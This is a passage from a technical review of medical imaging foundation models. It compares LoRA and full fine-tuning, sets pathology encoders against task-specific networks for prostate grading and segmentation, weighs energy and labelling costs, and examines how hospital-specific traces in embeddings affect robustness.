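Always giving the same answer would score 0.50, so the linear probes learned little. The differences between LoRA and the fully fine-tuned networks were not statistically significant. One of the fully fine-tuned networks, a Swin Transformer, has 88 million weights, about 30,000 times the number of labelled cells. Full fine-tuning still worked, which is evidence against the view that it fails on small medical datasets.

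Banerjee, Weiss and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning did well because it uses a network's full capacity. Their experiment can't establish this, because they did not fully fine-tune any of the pathology encoders, and the models trained on photographs differed from those encoders in design and size.

Frozen pathology encoders sometimes beat ordinary networks. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Al Mamun (2026) found that GigaPath, UNI and CONCH each beat EfficientNet-B0 on breast tissue, even with their weights frozen. EfficientNet-B0 is a small network and was trained from scratch, whereas the networks that did so well on dividing cells had the advantage of pretraining on photographs.

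### Very few labels

Rare diseases have few labelled images, so LoRA would be of little use for them if it needed thousands. Dausort, Godelaine and colleagues (2024) tested it with 1 to 50 images per class in *Exploring Foundation Models Fine-Tuning for Cytology Classification*. They used four datasets of loose cells, such as those from cervical smears, and five models, including UNI and the general-purpose CLIP.

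They first trained a linear classifier on each frozen encoder with the full training data. UNI had the highest average accuracy, 88.9%, and CLIP scored 83.6%. They then adapted the encoders with rank-2 LoRA and only a few images. On three of the four datasets, which have two, four and five classes, CLIP needed just one or two images per class, at most ten in total, to beat its own linear classifier. On the fourth, HiCervix, which has 25 classes, it needed 50 images per class, or 4.4% of the data.

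Dausort and colleagues' ten-image result required more than ten labelled images, so the adaptation was less easy than it sounds. They used a labelled validation set to choose the learning rate separately for every combination of model, dataset and number of images, which a hospital with only ten labelled images couldn't do.

LoRA's advantage was clearer with more data. With LoRA, a larger version of CLIP reached 80.2% on the full HiCervix dataset, compared with 64.1% for the best frozen encoder, UNI. It needed only 70% of the data to beat the previous best model, HierSwin, which has 62 times as many trainable weights. CLIP also adapted better than UNI when there were few images, although UNI had the better frozen embeddings. Dausort and colleagues suggest that UNI's pretraining on tissue was less useful for loose cells, which lack tissue structure.

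### Full fine-tuning of medical models

The experiments on cells do not show what happens when a laboratory retrains every weight of a pathology foundation model. *Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Predominant Growth Pattern Prediction in Lung Adenocarcinoma* (Perez-Herrera, Garcia-Gonzalez and Lopez-Linares, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Lung adenocarcinoma grows in five main patterns, and the most common pattern in a tumour helps predict the patient's outcome. The team apparently used full fine-tuning, since they leave parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA for future work.

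They fine-tuned five pathology encoders, and one pretrained on photographs, on 3,226 labelled tiles. They then predicted the main pattern on 143 slides from a different source. One method used a majority vote, giving each slide the pattern assigned to the most tiles. The other trained an attention aggregator on the slides' own labels. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the pathologists on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

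| Encoder | Majority vote, frozen | Majority vote, fine-tuned | Aggregator, frozen | Aggregator, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| UNI | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| UNI2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Virchow2 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| GigaPath | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ViT-L, pretrained on photographs | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

With majority voting, fine-tuning improved every encoder. With the aggregator, fine-tuning raised GigaPath's score from 0.52 to 0.70, the best in the study, but lowered Virchow2's from 0.56 to 0.24. The changes for CONCH and UNI2 are too small to mean much, because scores varied by about 0.1 between the five rounds of testing. Only 5 of the 143 slides had the rarest pattern.

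Majority voting gives the fairer comparison because the frozen and fine-tuned versions of each encoder used the same 3,226 labelled tiles for training. With the aggregator, only the fine-tuned versions used those tiles, so some of GigaPath's gain may come from the additional labels.

Perez-Herrera and colleagues offer two explanations for Virchow2's collapse: sensitivity to the training settings, and the aggregator's compression of its embeddings from 2,560 numbers to 512. Compression alone can't explain the collapse, because the frozen version's embeddings were compressed the same way and it scored 0.56. Fine-tuning hadn't erased the useful information either, since the fine-tuned Virchow2 reached 0.48 on the same slides by majority vote. The problem probably arose when the team trained the aggregator on the new embeddings. They used the same learning rate for all six encoders and don't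 mention training a linear probe first, so different settings might have prevented the collapse.

Scores with frozen encoders poorly predicted which encoder would do best after fine-tuning. GigaPath had ranked fourth of the six with a frozen encoder and an aggregator. As in the experiments on loose cells, a laboratory that relied on a benchmark of frozen features might have fine-tuned the wrong encoder.

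Adapting pathology encoders has also worked better in other tests, including Kumar and colleagues' single-GPU experiment on a lung cancer mutation. *PathoTune* (2024) tested prompt tuning, which trains extra inputs to the encoder instead of changing its weights. On several sets of tissue images, prompt tuning clearly beat linear probing and came close to full fine-tuning while training 5.9% as many parameters. A model pretrained on photographs and adapted this way did far better than a pathology model with a linear probe, so for these fairly early pathology models, the adaptation method mattered more than pretraining on tissue.

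Ammeling and colleagues summarise a broader 2025 comparison by Lee and colleagues, which covered four pathology foundation models and 20 datasets. One part compared five strategies: linear probing, full fine-tuning, partial fine-tuning, parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, and fully supervised training. Lee and colleagues concluded that LoRA was the most efficient and effective way to adapt a model to varied datasets for the same kind of classification task. *TAP-Path* concludes more cautiously from their work that the best strategy depends on the setting.

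Chest X-rays allow a cleaner comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Less Could Be Better* (Lian, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used both methods to adapt two models pretrained on chest X-rays to three datasets, with 1%, 10% or 100% of the labels. LoRA had the higher AUROC in 13 of the 18 comparisons. On average, its AUROC was 0.008 higher with 1% of the labels and 0.006 higher with 10%, but 0.001 lower with all of them.

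The largest gap was 0.029, in favour of LoRA, so full fine-tuning still worked reasonably well even when labels were scarce. Lian and colleagues also found a hint of forgetting. Pretraining one model for twice as long raised its score by 0.012 with LoRA but did not help with full fine-tuning. They suggest that LoRA preserved more of what the model had learned because it changed only 0.3% as many weights as full fine-tuning did. This result came from one model on one dataset, and they didn't test directly for forgetting.

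### Adapting an encoder to a kind of tissue

Most of these experiments adapted an encoder to a single task. CRISP, the model for diagnosis during surgery, was instead adapted to frozen tissue, which a laboratory can freeze, cut and stain within minutes while the operation continues. Frozen tissue looks different from the chemically preserved tissue on which most pathology encoders were trained.

*A clinical-grade universal foundation model for intraoperative pathology* built CRISP by adapting Virchow2 with LoRA on more than 50 million tiles from 81,667 slides of frozen tissue. It then left the adapted encoder unchanged and trained aggregators on its embeddings, as other laboratories do with the original Virchow2.

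On 21 tests of whether a growth was benign or malignant, CRISP had an average AUROC of 0.970. With the cutoff set to detect 90% of cancers, its median specificity was 0.917, which was 8.0% higher than Virchow2's. For a test on rare tumours, the developers trained an aggregator on 1,573 slides from six parts of the body. CRISP scored 0.993 in one group of patients, barely above Virchow2's 0.992, and 0.974 in another, where Virchow2 scored 0.916. The developers also followed 2,071 patients through surgery, and CRISP had an overall AUROC of 0.975 without further training.

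The comparison with Virchow2 is good evidence that LoRA can improve a large pathology encoder, because CRISP differs from Virchow2 mainly in its extra training on frozen tissue. However, CRISP's developers designed the tests, and some slides came from hospitals that had also supplied training data. CRISP averaged 0.967 on the 14 of 21 tests that used slides from new hospitals.

Few hospitals could repeat this work, because few have 81,667 suitable slides. But one well-equipped team can adapt an encoder to frozen tissue, and other hospitals can then use the adapted encoder with its weights fixed. Developers could also use LoRA this way to make encoders less sensitive to differences between scanners and stains.

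### What would count as easy?

The best method depends on how many labels a laboratory has and whether they describe single cells or whole slides. For single cells, LoRA clearly beat linear probing with a few thousand labels, and fully fine-tuning a smaller network worked about as well. With a few dozen labels, LoRA may still be better, but the evidence is weaker because researchers used additional labels to choose the settings. For whole slides, full fine-tuning produced large gains in one study with 876 patients and in another with 143 slides and 3,226 labelled tiles, but the second study also had the worst failure. In the chest X-ray experiments, LoRA's small advantage over full fine-tuning disappeared when labels were plentiful.

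Hardware is a smaller obstacle than Tizhoosh suggests, at least for tiles. Ammeling and colleagues ran all their experiments on a workstation with one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adapted seven pathology encoders with LoRA in 1.0 to 7.8 hours each, using one H100 for training and another for testing. Fine-tuning on whole slides can take days, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' mutation experiment.

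A bigger problem is that fine-tuning is unreliable. "Easy" fine-tuning should mean that a laboratory can apply a published recipe to a new encoder and a new task, using the labels it already has, and expect better results than a linear probe gives. Full fine-tuning doesn't meet that standard yet, since one recipe produced both the best and the worst aggregator scores in the lung cancer study. LoRA comes closer, but an individual run can still go wrong.

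A laboratory can guard against poor fine-tuning results by also training a linear probe and keeping whichever model does better on labelled validation cases. The probe takes very little extra compute, but the validation cases are harder to spare, especially for a rare disease, where a department may have only a few dozen labelled slides in total.

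## Do foundation models beat models trained for one task?

Foundation models outperform single-task models when there are few labelled cases. A good single-task model trained on tens of thousands of labelled cases can match or outperform them, at least when the foundation model's weights stay frozen. The resources needed also depend on the number of tasks, because many tasks can share one large encoder.

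### Prostate biopsies

In 2025, Mulliqi and colleagues published the largest validation yet of AI for diagnosing and grading prostate cancer. They used more than 100,000 needle biopsies from 7,342 patients at 15 sites in 11 countries. Pathologists give each prostate cancer a Gleason score, based on how abnormal its glands look, and convert the score to an ISUP grade from 1 to 5, which helps doctors choose a treatment.

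The team compared three systems that differed mainly in their encoders. Two used the foundation models UNI and Virchow2, with frozen weights and a trained attention aggregator. The third, later named GleasonAI, used a much smaller encoder, EfficientNet-V2-S, and was trained end to end. The team trained all three on the same Swedish and Norwegian slides. The group's later papers give the number of slides as 51,247 or 61,483.

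The foundation models were useful when labelled slides were scarce. As the number of labels grew, the three systems' performance converged, and GleasonAI sometimes did better. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, the foundation models generalised better only with 1% to 15% of the training data. If that second-hand figure is right and refers to slides, the foundation models lost their advantage at roughly 8,000 to 9,000 labelled slides.

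One would expect this kind of crossover from the two training methods. A frozen encoder supplies useful embeddings from the start, and the aggregator has relatively few weights to learn, so it can learn a lot from a small training set, but the embeddings never improve. End-to-end training also has to set the encoder's millions of weights, which takes many more labels, but the encoder can keep learning details that matter for prostate cancer. The vendor's summary fits this explanation. Going from 1% to 100% of the training data reportedly cut GleasonAI's clinically significant errors by 69.7%, compared with 20.9% for UNI and 19.1% for Virchow2.

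### The most serious errors

The group defined its most clinically significant errors in advance as giving a benign sample a grade of 2 or higher, or calling a cancer of grade 2 or higher benign. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) counted these errors for the same three systems on slides from 185 patients in Erbil, Iraq. The counts of missed cancers and false alarms below are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. Agreement is weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones.

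| Result | GleasonAI | UNI | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, out of 175 slides | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Benign slides called cancer, out of 164 | 9 | 24 | 19 |
| Clinically significant errors, out of 337 slides | 5 (1.5%) | 16 (4.7%) | 7 (2.1%) |
| Agreement with a pathologist on grade, all slides | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on grade, cancers only | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

GleasonAI did better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. On cancers alone, UNI agreed with the pathologist slightly more often than GleasonAI did, though the confidence intervals of all three systems overlap.

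GleasonAI made five serious errors and Virchow2 made seven, but this difference is also uncertain. Another pathologist re-read the nine slides on which at least two systems had made a serious error. These included every slide on which GleasonAI or Virchow2 had made one. If that pathologist was right, the two systems made only one serious error each. The pathologist also cleared UNI of eight serious errors but did not re-read the slides on which it had made seven others.

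*Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* tested the systems on 510 slides so ambiguous that pathologists had ordered an extra stain. The foundation models were also slightly more sensitive and less specific there, but overall performance was similar. The balance between sensitivity and specificity depends on the cutoff, so this difference doesn't make either kind of model better. In Iraq, though, UNI also had a lower AUROC than GleasonAI, 0.916 against 0.966.

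### Slides from the archive

In May 2026, Ji and colleagues tested the three systems on 10,366 biopsy cores that Swedish hospitals collected from 1,028 patients between 1998 and 2015. Stains can fade and tissue can degrade with age, and laboratories used to prepare slides differently.

The samples came from two collections, one covering 5 regions and the other 14. The foundation models had higher sensitivity than GleasonAI in 4 of the 5 regions and 13 of the 14, but usually lower specificity. GleasonAI agreed most closely with the pathologist on the Gleason score in 4 of the 5 regions and 7 of the 14, and came second to a foundation model in the rest.

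The systems differed most clearly on older samples. All three performed similarly on recent ones, but UNI and Virchow2 did progressively worse as the samples got older, while GleasonAI's weighted kappa for ISUP grade stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across five periods. Ji and colleagues suggest that training the encoder on the task may have made it less sensitive to differences caused by sample ageing and older laboratory methods. This stability would be valuable in research that follows patients for decades, but it matters less for diagnosing a fresh biopsy. The team describes its comparison with the foundation models as exploratory.

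### Were the foundation models at a disadvantage?

These prostate studies compare two ways of training as well as two kinds of model. GleasonAI's encoder was updated during training on tens of thousands of prostate slides, while UNI's and Virchow2's encoders stayed frozen. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning Virchow2 on the same slides, or freezing GleasonAI's encoder before training on them. After fine-tuning, a small network first trained on photographs also beat frozen pathology encoders at classifying dividing cells.

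The researchers also built GleasonAI themselves and could tailor its design to prostate biopsies, whereas they used UNI and Virchow2 as published. Mulliqi and two senior colleagues own shares in Clinsight AB. However, the group published a protocol, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025), and specified its primary analyses in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results.

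A study of prostate MRI illustrates how much freezing can affect such a comparison. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFound*, pretrained two encoders on more than 22,000 three-dimensional MRI volumes from 5,000 patients. During pretraining, the encoders learned to reconstruct hidden parts of each volume. The team then tested them on 11 tasks against specialised models trained on the same labelled data. These are the AUROCs for the better encoder, ProFound-Conv:

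| Task | ProFound-Conv, fine-tuned | ProFound-Conv, frozen | Same design, no pretraining | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a radiologist would suspect cancer | 0.761 | 0.507 | 0.597 | 0.732 |
| Separating higher from lower Gleason grades | 0.735 | 0.506 | 0.596 | 0.591 |
| Finding which zones of the prostate contain cancer | 0.660 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.613 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the specialised models easily beat ProFound-Conv on the first two tasks when its encoder was frozen, but fine-tuning reversed the result. A network with the same design but no pretraining did worse on all three tasks, so ProFound-Conv's lead does not come from its design alone.

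Fine-tuning did not always help. ProFound's other encoder, a transformer, scored 0.498 on Gleason grades after fine-tuning, no better than guessing. ResNet-18, a small specialised network, estimated prostate volume more accurately than ProFound, with an average error of 8.3 millilitres compared with 11.3 for the better ProFound encoder.

ProFound is a foundation model for one organ, so its success only partly supports the case for very broad pretraining. RadFM, trained on 16 million pairs of scans and text covering many parts of the body, scored 0.557 on Gleason grades, below the specialised ResNet-18. RadDiag, another general radiology model, scored 0.720. Like Mulliqi's group, Wang and colleagues built the model they were promoting.

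### Outlining organs and tumours in scans

In radiology, foundation models have an unusually strong task-specific competitor, nnU-Net, which outlines organs and tumours. It adapts its training setup to each dataset and trains a new network from scratch. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites research showing that many of the papers that reported beating U-Net, the older design on which nnU-Net builds, compared their models with a poorly configured U-Net.

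*nnFoundation* (2026) therefore provides a tougher test. It introduces two models pretrained on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans and uses 108 datasets to test segmentation, classification, detection, image search and report writing. The paper's own convolutional model, nnFoundation-CNN, was the only foundation model in the comparison that beat nnU-Net at segmentation.

This result shows that large-scale pretraining can improve on nnU-Net, a strong specialist that trains a separate network for every dataset. But most of the foundation models that nnFoundation's developers compared did not improve on it, and those developers also designed the benchmark.

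The strength of nnU-Net is also a reason for caution about ProFound's segmentation results. On tumours in all patients, ProFound-Conv had a Dice score of 0.429, compared with 0.416 for a U-Net. The difference was statistically significant but small, and Wang and colleagues did not report a comparison with nnU-Net.

### Rare diseases and expensive labels

ProFound's advantage was clearer when labels were scarce. Wang and colleagues trained it and the U-Net to outline tumours using between 8 and 128 labelled cases, and ProFound did better at every size. With 32 cases, its Dice score was 0.276, far below its score with the full training set, so pretraining reduced the need for labels but did not remove it.

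Even a large training set can leave a task-specific model with few examples of a rare disease. On the ambiguous biopsies, GleasonAI initially missed a probable case of ductal adenocarcinoma, a subtype that makes up about 0.17% of prostate cancers. At that rate, even if all 4,467 patients in its training set had cancer, only about eight would have had this subtype. Lowering GleasonAI's cutoff for cancer from 50% to 1% caught the case but produced more false alarms. The researchers did not report whether UNI or Virchow2 recognised it, so the case does not show that a foundation model solves the problem.

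Biomarkers such as gene mutations pose a similar problem, because each label may require a separate laboratory test. A hospital might have thousands of slides from lung cancer patients but test results for only a few hundred of them. Foundation models are attractive here, but the benchmark by Neidlinger and colleagues doesn't measure the size of their advantage on its 19 biomarker tasks, because it included no task-specific network.

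A model trained for one task can sometimes match foundation models without tens of thousands of labels. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compared models on small images of cells. With training limited to 4,096 labelled images, a compact transformer trained from scratch classified them at least as well as the foundation models. A simple task on single cells may need far fewer labels than grading a prostate biopsy from a whole slide.

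### Energy

Mulliqi and colleagues found that the foundation models used up to 35 times more energy than GleasonAI. OwnYourAI attributes that figure to Virchow2 and reports about 11 times for UNI. Both figures cover energy used on the prostate task, but the paper's abstract does not separate training from diagnosis.

The difference in energy use is roughly what one would expect from running the encoders. A transformer performs about one multiplication per weight for each patch of a tile, so Virchow2, with 632 million weights and 256 patches, needs about 160 billion multiplications per tile. EfficientNet-V2-S needs roughly 4 billion for a tile of 256 by 256 pixels, or one-fortieth as many. Energy use doesn't follow the number of multiplications exactly, but the ratio makes sense without counting the energy used to pretrain Virchow2.

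In the study of single cells, UNI was also slower than the compact transformer, taking about 25 milliseconds per image compared with a few milliseconds. UNI needed more than a gigabyte of storage.

Foundation models don't all need as much computation as today's largest encoders, because developers can shrink a model after training it. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) presents LitePath, whose compact encoder learned to reproduce the outputs of Virchow2 and two other large models. LitePath also selects which tiles to process for each task. It has 28 times fewer weights than Virchow2 and performs 403.5 times fewer operations, yet it kept 99.71% of Virchow2's average AUROC across 37 patient groups.

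### One task or twenty

The energy comparison covers a single task, which is the least favourable case for a large encoder. An article by the head of PathAI, The Pathologist's *what are foundation models doing for pathology*, describes the usual alternative, in which many small task models share one encoder. If Virchow2 uses 35 times as much energy per slide as a small network, and the aggregators use almost none, a shared Virchow2 uses about as much energy as separate small networks at 35 tasks. For UNI, which uses 11 times as much, the two are equal at 11 tasks.

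Labels can matter much more than energy. Consider a hospital that analyses 100,000 slides a year. **All figures in this example are illustrative**, apart from the ratio of 35, which comes from the prostate study and here stands for the ratio of running costs:

- A label costs $10. A small task-specific network needs 3,000 labelled slides, and a frozen foundation model needs 1,000 to reach the same accuracy.
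- Training costs $1,000 for each small network and $500 for each aggregator, including the embeddings of the labelled slides.
- Running a small network costs 1 cent per slide, and running the large encoder costs 35 cents. The aggregators cost almost nothing to run.

| First-year cost | One task, small network | One task, large encoder | Twenty tasks, separate small networks | Twenty tasks, shared large encoder |
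|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | $30,000 | $10,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Training | $1,000 | $500 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Running | $1,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Total | $32,000 | $45,500 | $640,000 | $245,000 |

For n tasks, separate small networks cost $32,000 × n, while the shared encoder costs $10,500 × n + $35,000. The shared encoder is therefore more expensive for one task but cheaper for two or more.

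The result changes if the hospital already has the labels, for example because its pathology reports record every diagnosis. Twenty separate networks then cost $40,000, compared with $45,000 for the shared encoder, and sharing becomes cheaper only at 24 tasks. Prostate grading is close to this situation because pathologists routinely grade biopsies. Detecting a rare mutation is closer to the first case because someone has to pay for each new label.

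Tasks can't share embeddings once the encoder is fine-tuned for each one. Running twenty fine-tuned copies of the large encoder would cost $700,000 a year, more than the total cost of the separate small networks. A hospital could fine-tune only for the few tasks where it improves accuracy most and let the others share the frozen encoder. A compact model such as LitePath needs far fewer computing operations. If running costs fell in proportion, the large encoder's $35,000 a year would drop to about $87, and the foundation model would be cheaper than a small network even for a single task that needed new labels.

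## Do adapted models keep working in another hospital?

Sharing one encoder among many hospitals saves money only if the encoder works on slides from all of them. Some adapted models do work on slides from new hospitals, as CRISP did in its developers' tests. But pathology encoders' embeddings also contain information about which hospital a slide came from, so a classifier trained on them can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In 2026, two teams showed that fine-tuning can greatly reduce this hospital information. Neither tested whether this would make patients' diagnoses more accurate.

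### How a hospital leaves traces in an embedding

Laboratories cut and stain tissue differently, and scanners vary slightly in how they render colour and sharpness. The random colour shifts used in pretraining only roughly imitate these differences. A hospital's typical shade of purple stain also recurs across thousands of tiles. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that self-supervised learning rewards an encoder for capturing recurring patterns, whether their cause is biological or technical.

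In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen measured these traces in 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types from five medical centres. A linear classifier trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the cancer type of 83.0% of the tiles and the centre of 99.3%. For UNI, the figures were 71.3% and 95.6%. In a later study of 20 encoders, classifiers identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part.

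Like pen marks on slides, these traces become dangerous when they correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first is 1 for tumour and −1 for healthy tissue, and the second is 1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. If all the training tiles from A show tumour and all those from B are healthy, the two numbers are always equal, and a classifier can use either. In real embeddings the hospital is often easier to identify than the disease, so training may give it more weight. If the disease number has a weight of 1 and the hospital number a weight of 2, a tumour tile from hospital B scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier labels it healthy.

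BIFOLD describes a real case in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

Grisi and colleagues measured how much such shortcuts can reduce accuracy. They trained linear classifiers to detect cancer in prostate biopsies from two hospitals, using embeddings from four whole-slide models. They made 11 versions of the training set, all with the same number of slides, and varied the link between hospital and diagnosis from none to complete. They then tested the classifiers on slides with no such link. Averaged over the whole range, the classifiers lost 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy with GigaPath, 18.9% with TITAN, 7.8% with PRISM and 6.5% with a newer model called MOOZY.

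The errors in the study by de Jong and colleagues also seemed to be linked to the medical centre a tile came from. They classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the tiles with the most similar embeddings, and examined the neighbours that had voted for a wrong answer. For the two cancers with tiles from all five centres, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would be expected to come from the tile's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that centre.

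A linear classifier can learn to ignore the entries that record the centre, but it was also more likely to misclassify the tiles that the neighbour vote got wrong because of the centre. This suggests that the centre affects linear classifiers too, but doesn't prove it, because some tiles may be hard for any method.

### Two versions of the robustness index

Two metrics are called the "robustness index", and their scores are not interchangeable. Both measure whether a tile's nearest neighbours are biologically similar to it or merely come from the same hospital.

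De Jong and colleagues introduced the first version in 2025. It is a ratio, with counts added up over the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does. The ratio has no fixed upper limit.

The second version belongs to PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It counts only two kinds of neighbour. SO neighbours have the same biological class as the tile but come from another hospital, and OS neighbours have another class but come from the same hospital. The index is

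SO / (SO + OS)

It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two kinds are equally common. For each dataset, the benchmark uses the median, across encoders, of the number of neighbours that gave each encoder its best accuracy in a neighbour vote.

Here is an example with three tiles and 11 neighbours each:

| Neighbours | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, same hospital | 5 | 6 | 11 | 22 |
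| Same class, other hospital (SO) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Other class, same hospital (OS) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Other class, other hospital | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

PathoROB's index is 6 / (6 + 3) = 0.67. The 2025 ratio for the same neighbours is (22 + 6) / (22 + 3) = 1.12. The 22 neighbours that match in both respects are in both the numerator and the denominator, which brings the ratio closer to 1. PathoROB leaves them out because they could be close for either reason. For any one set of neighbours, a ratio of 1 corresponds to an index of 0.5, since both mean that SO and OS are equal.

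### What the two studies found

Virchow2 scored 1.2 on the 2025 ratio and was the only one of the ten publicly available foundation models to score above 1. The original Virchow scored 0.93, as did UNI2-h, a newer version of UNI. UNI itself scored 0.88, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

PathoROB covers about 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. All 20 encoders tested on it showed weaknesses. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports that the encoders' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, with a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. According to BIFOLD, image-text models and larger models trained on more varied data did best.

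An average over several datasets can hide a very low score on one of them. Grisi and colleagues obtained these results on PathoROB's Camelyon dataset, which contains 20,400 lymph node tiles from two hospitals. The two accuracy columns come from a vote among each tile's 11 nearest neighbours.

| Encoder | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, which hospital | PathoROB index | Tiles that count towards the index |
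|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 31% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 36% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.66 | 24% |
| GigaPath | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.38 | 14% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 17% |

UNI and Virchow2 are almost equally good at recognising tumour here, yet their index scores are far apart. Each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles, so a tile usually has neighbours from the same hospital and with the same tissue type, and their vote classifies it correctly. An ordinary accuracy test on a balanced dataset would therefore not reveal UNI's weakness, which would matter more if one hospital had supplied hardly any tumour tiles.

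The last column shows a flaw in the index, which ignores tiles that have no SO or OS neighbours, such as tile 3 in the worked example. On Camelyon most tiles have none, so UNI's score is calculated from a tenth of the tiles, and each encoder's score is calculated from a different set.

Grisi and colleagues propose a measure that covers every tile. For each one, they find the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away these are, and compare the average distances, d(SO) and d(OS):

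margin = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

If the SO neighbours are at an average distance of 0.2 and the OS neighbours at 0.3, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means the hospital outweighs the biology for that tile. This measure ranks the encoders in nearly the same order as PathoROB's index, but it also shows how many tiles are vulnerable. Even with Virchow2, 12.9% of the tiles had a margin of zero or below, and with UNI, 65.1% did.

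Other tests of robustness can give a different ranking. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested linear classifiers built on 12 frozen pathology encoders, using images altered with noise, blur, compression and stain changes. Phikon-v2 was among the best encoders, although it is near the bottom on PathoROB. Withstanding artificial changes to an image evidently doesn't ensure that an encoder can match tissue across real hospitals.

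The same team also grouped similar tiles and tested each classifier on groups left out of its training. The average drop in AUROC ranged from 0.02 on one dataset to 0.23 on another, though patients who appeared in both the training and test sets had probably inflated the original scores on the second dataset. Beyond about 600 million weights, larger encoders did no better. This fits PathoROB's results if the variety of the training slides matters more than the number of weights.

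### An earlier test with rotated tiles

Tissue has no right way up, so rotating a tile should not change its embedding much. Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024) tested this in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, using 12 encoders and tiles from 363 kidney cancer slides. They rotated each tile in steps of 15 degrees and checked how many of its ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. On average, PathDino kept 85% of them and Virchow 53%. Encoders trained on rotated images were significantly more stable. The test was slightly unfair at angles such as 45 degrees, because rotation also changes which tissue appears in the corners.

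Rotation now looks like a minor problem. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on nine pathology encoders. Predictions from a single view of each tile agreed with the average over eight rotated and mirrored views 97.0% of the time, and averaging raised balanced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Colour mattered far more. On a set of bowel tissue tiles, average balanced accuracy was 94.0% with standardised colours and 86.9% without.

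Rotating the tiles shifted the embeddings in that study about as much as it shifted those of general-purpose models. The predictions rarely changed because most embeddings were too far from the classifier's dividing line to cross it. A shift in an embedding therefore doesn't always cause an error, and a low robustness index doesn't always mean that a model will make errors, though the index does help to predict them. Across the 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested, those with higher scores lost less accuracy when hospital and diagnosis were correlated in the training data.

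### Correcting the images or the embeddings

The simplest fixes do not change the encoder. Stain normalisation recolours every tile to match a reference, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings to remove systematic differences between hospitals. Such methods substantially reduced errors caused by hospital differences in the PathoROB study, but in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* even the two together did not eliminate the drop in accuracy from one hospital to another.

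A laboratory can also train its classifier on more varied slides. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. UNI2, Virchow and TITAN held up well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with different staining.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, argue that the encoder itself has to change because corrections to the finished embedding don't go deep enough. When they plotted H-Optimus-0's embeddings of the same tissue from different scanners, each scanner's points formed a similar shape in a different place. This suggests that software could correct the embeddings by subtracting a fixed shift for each scanner. The team fine-tuned the encoder instead. It could then match tissue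 across scanners about eight layers earlier, and its final retrieval score rose from 0.91 to 0.99 out of 1. The results show that changing the deeper layers works, but the team didn't measure how well subtraction alone would have worked.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

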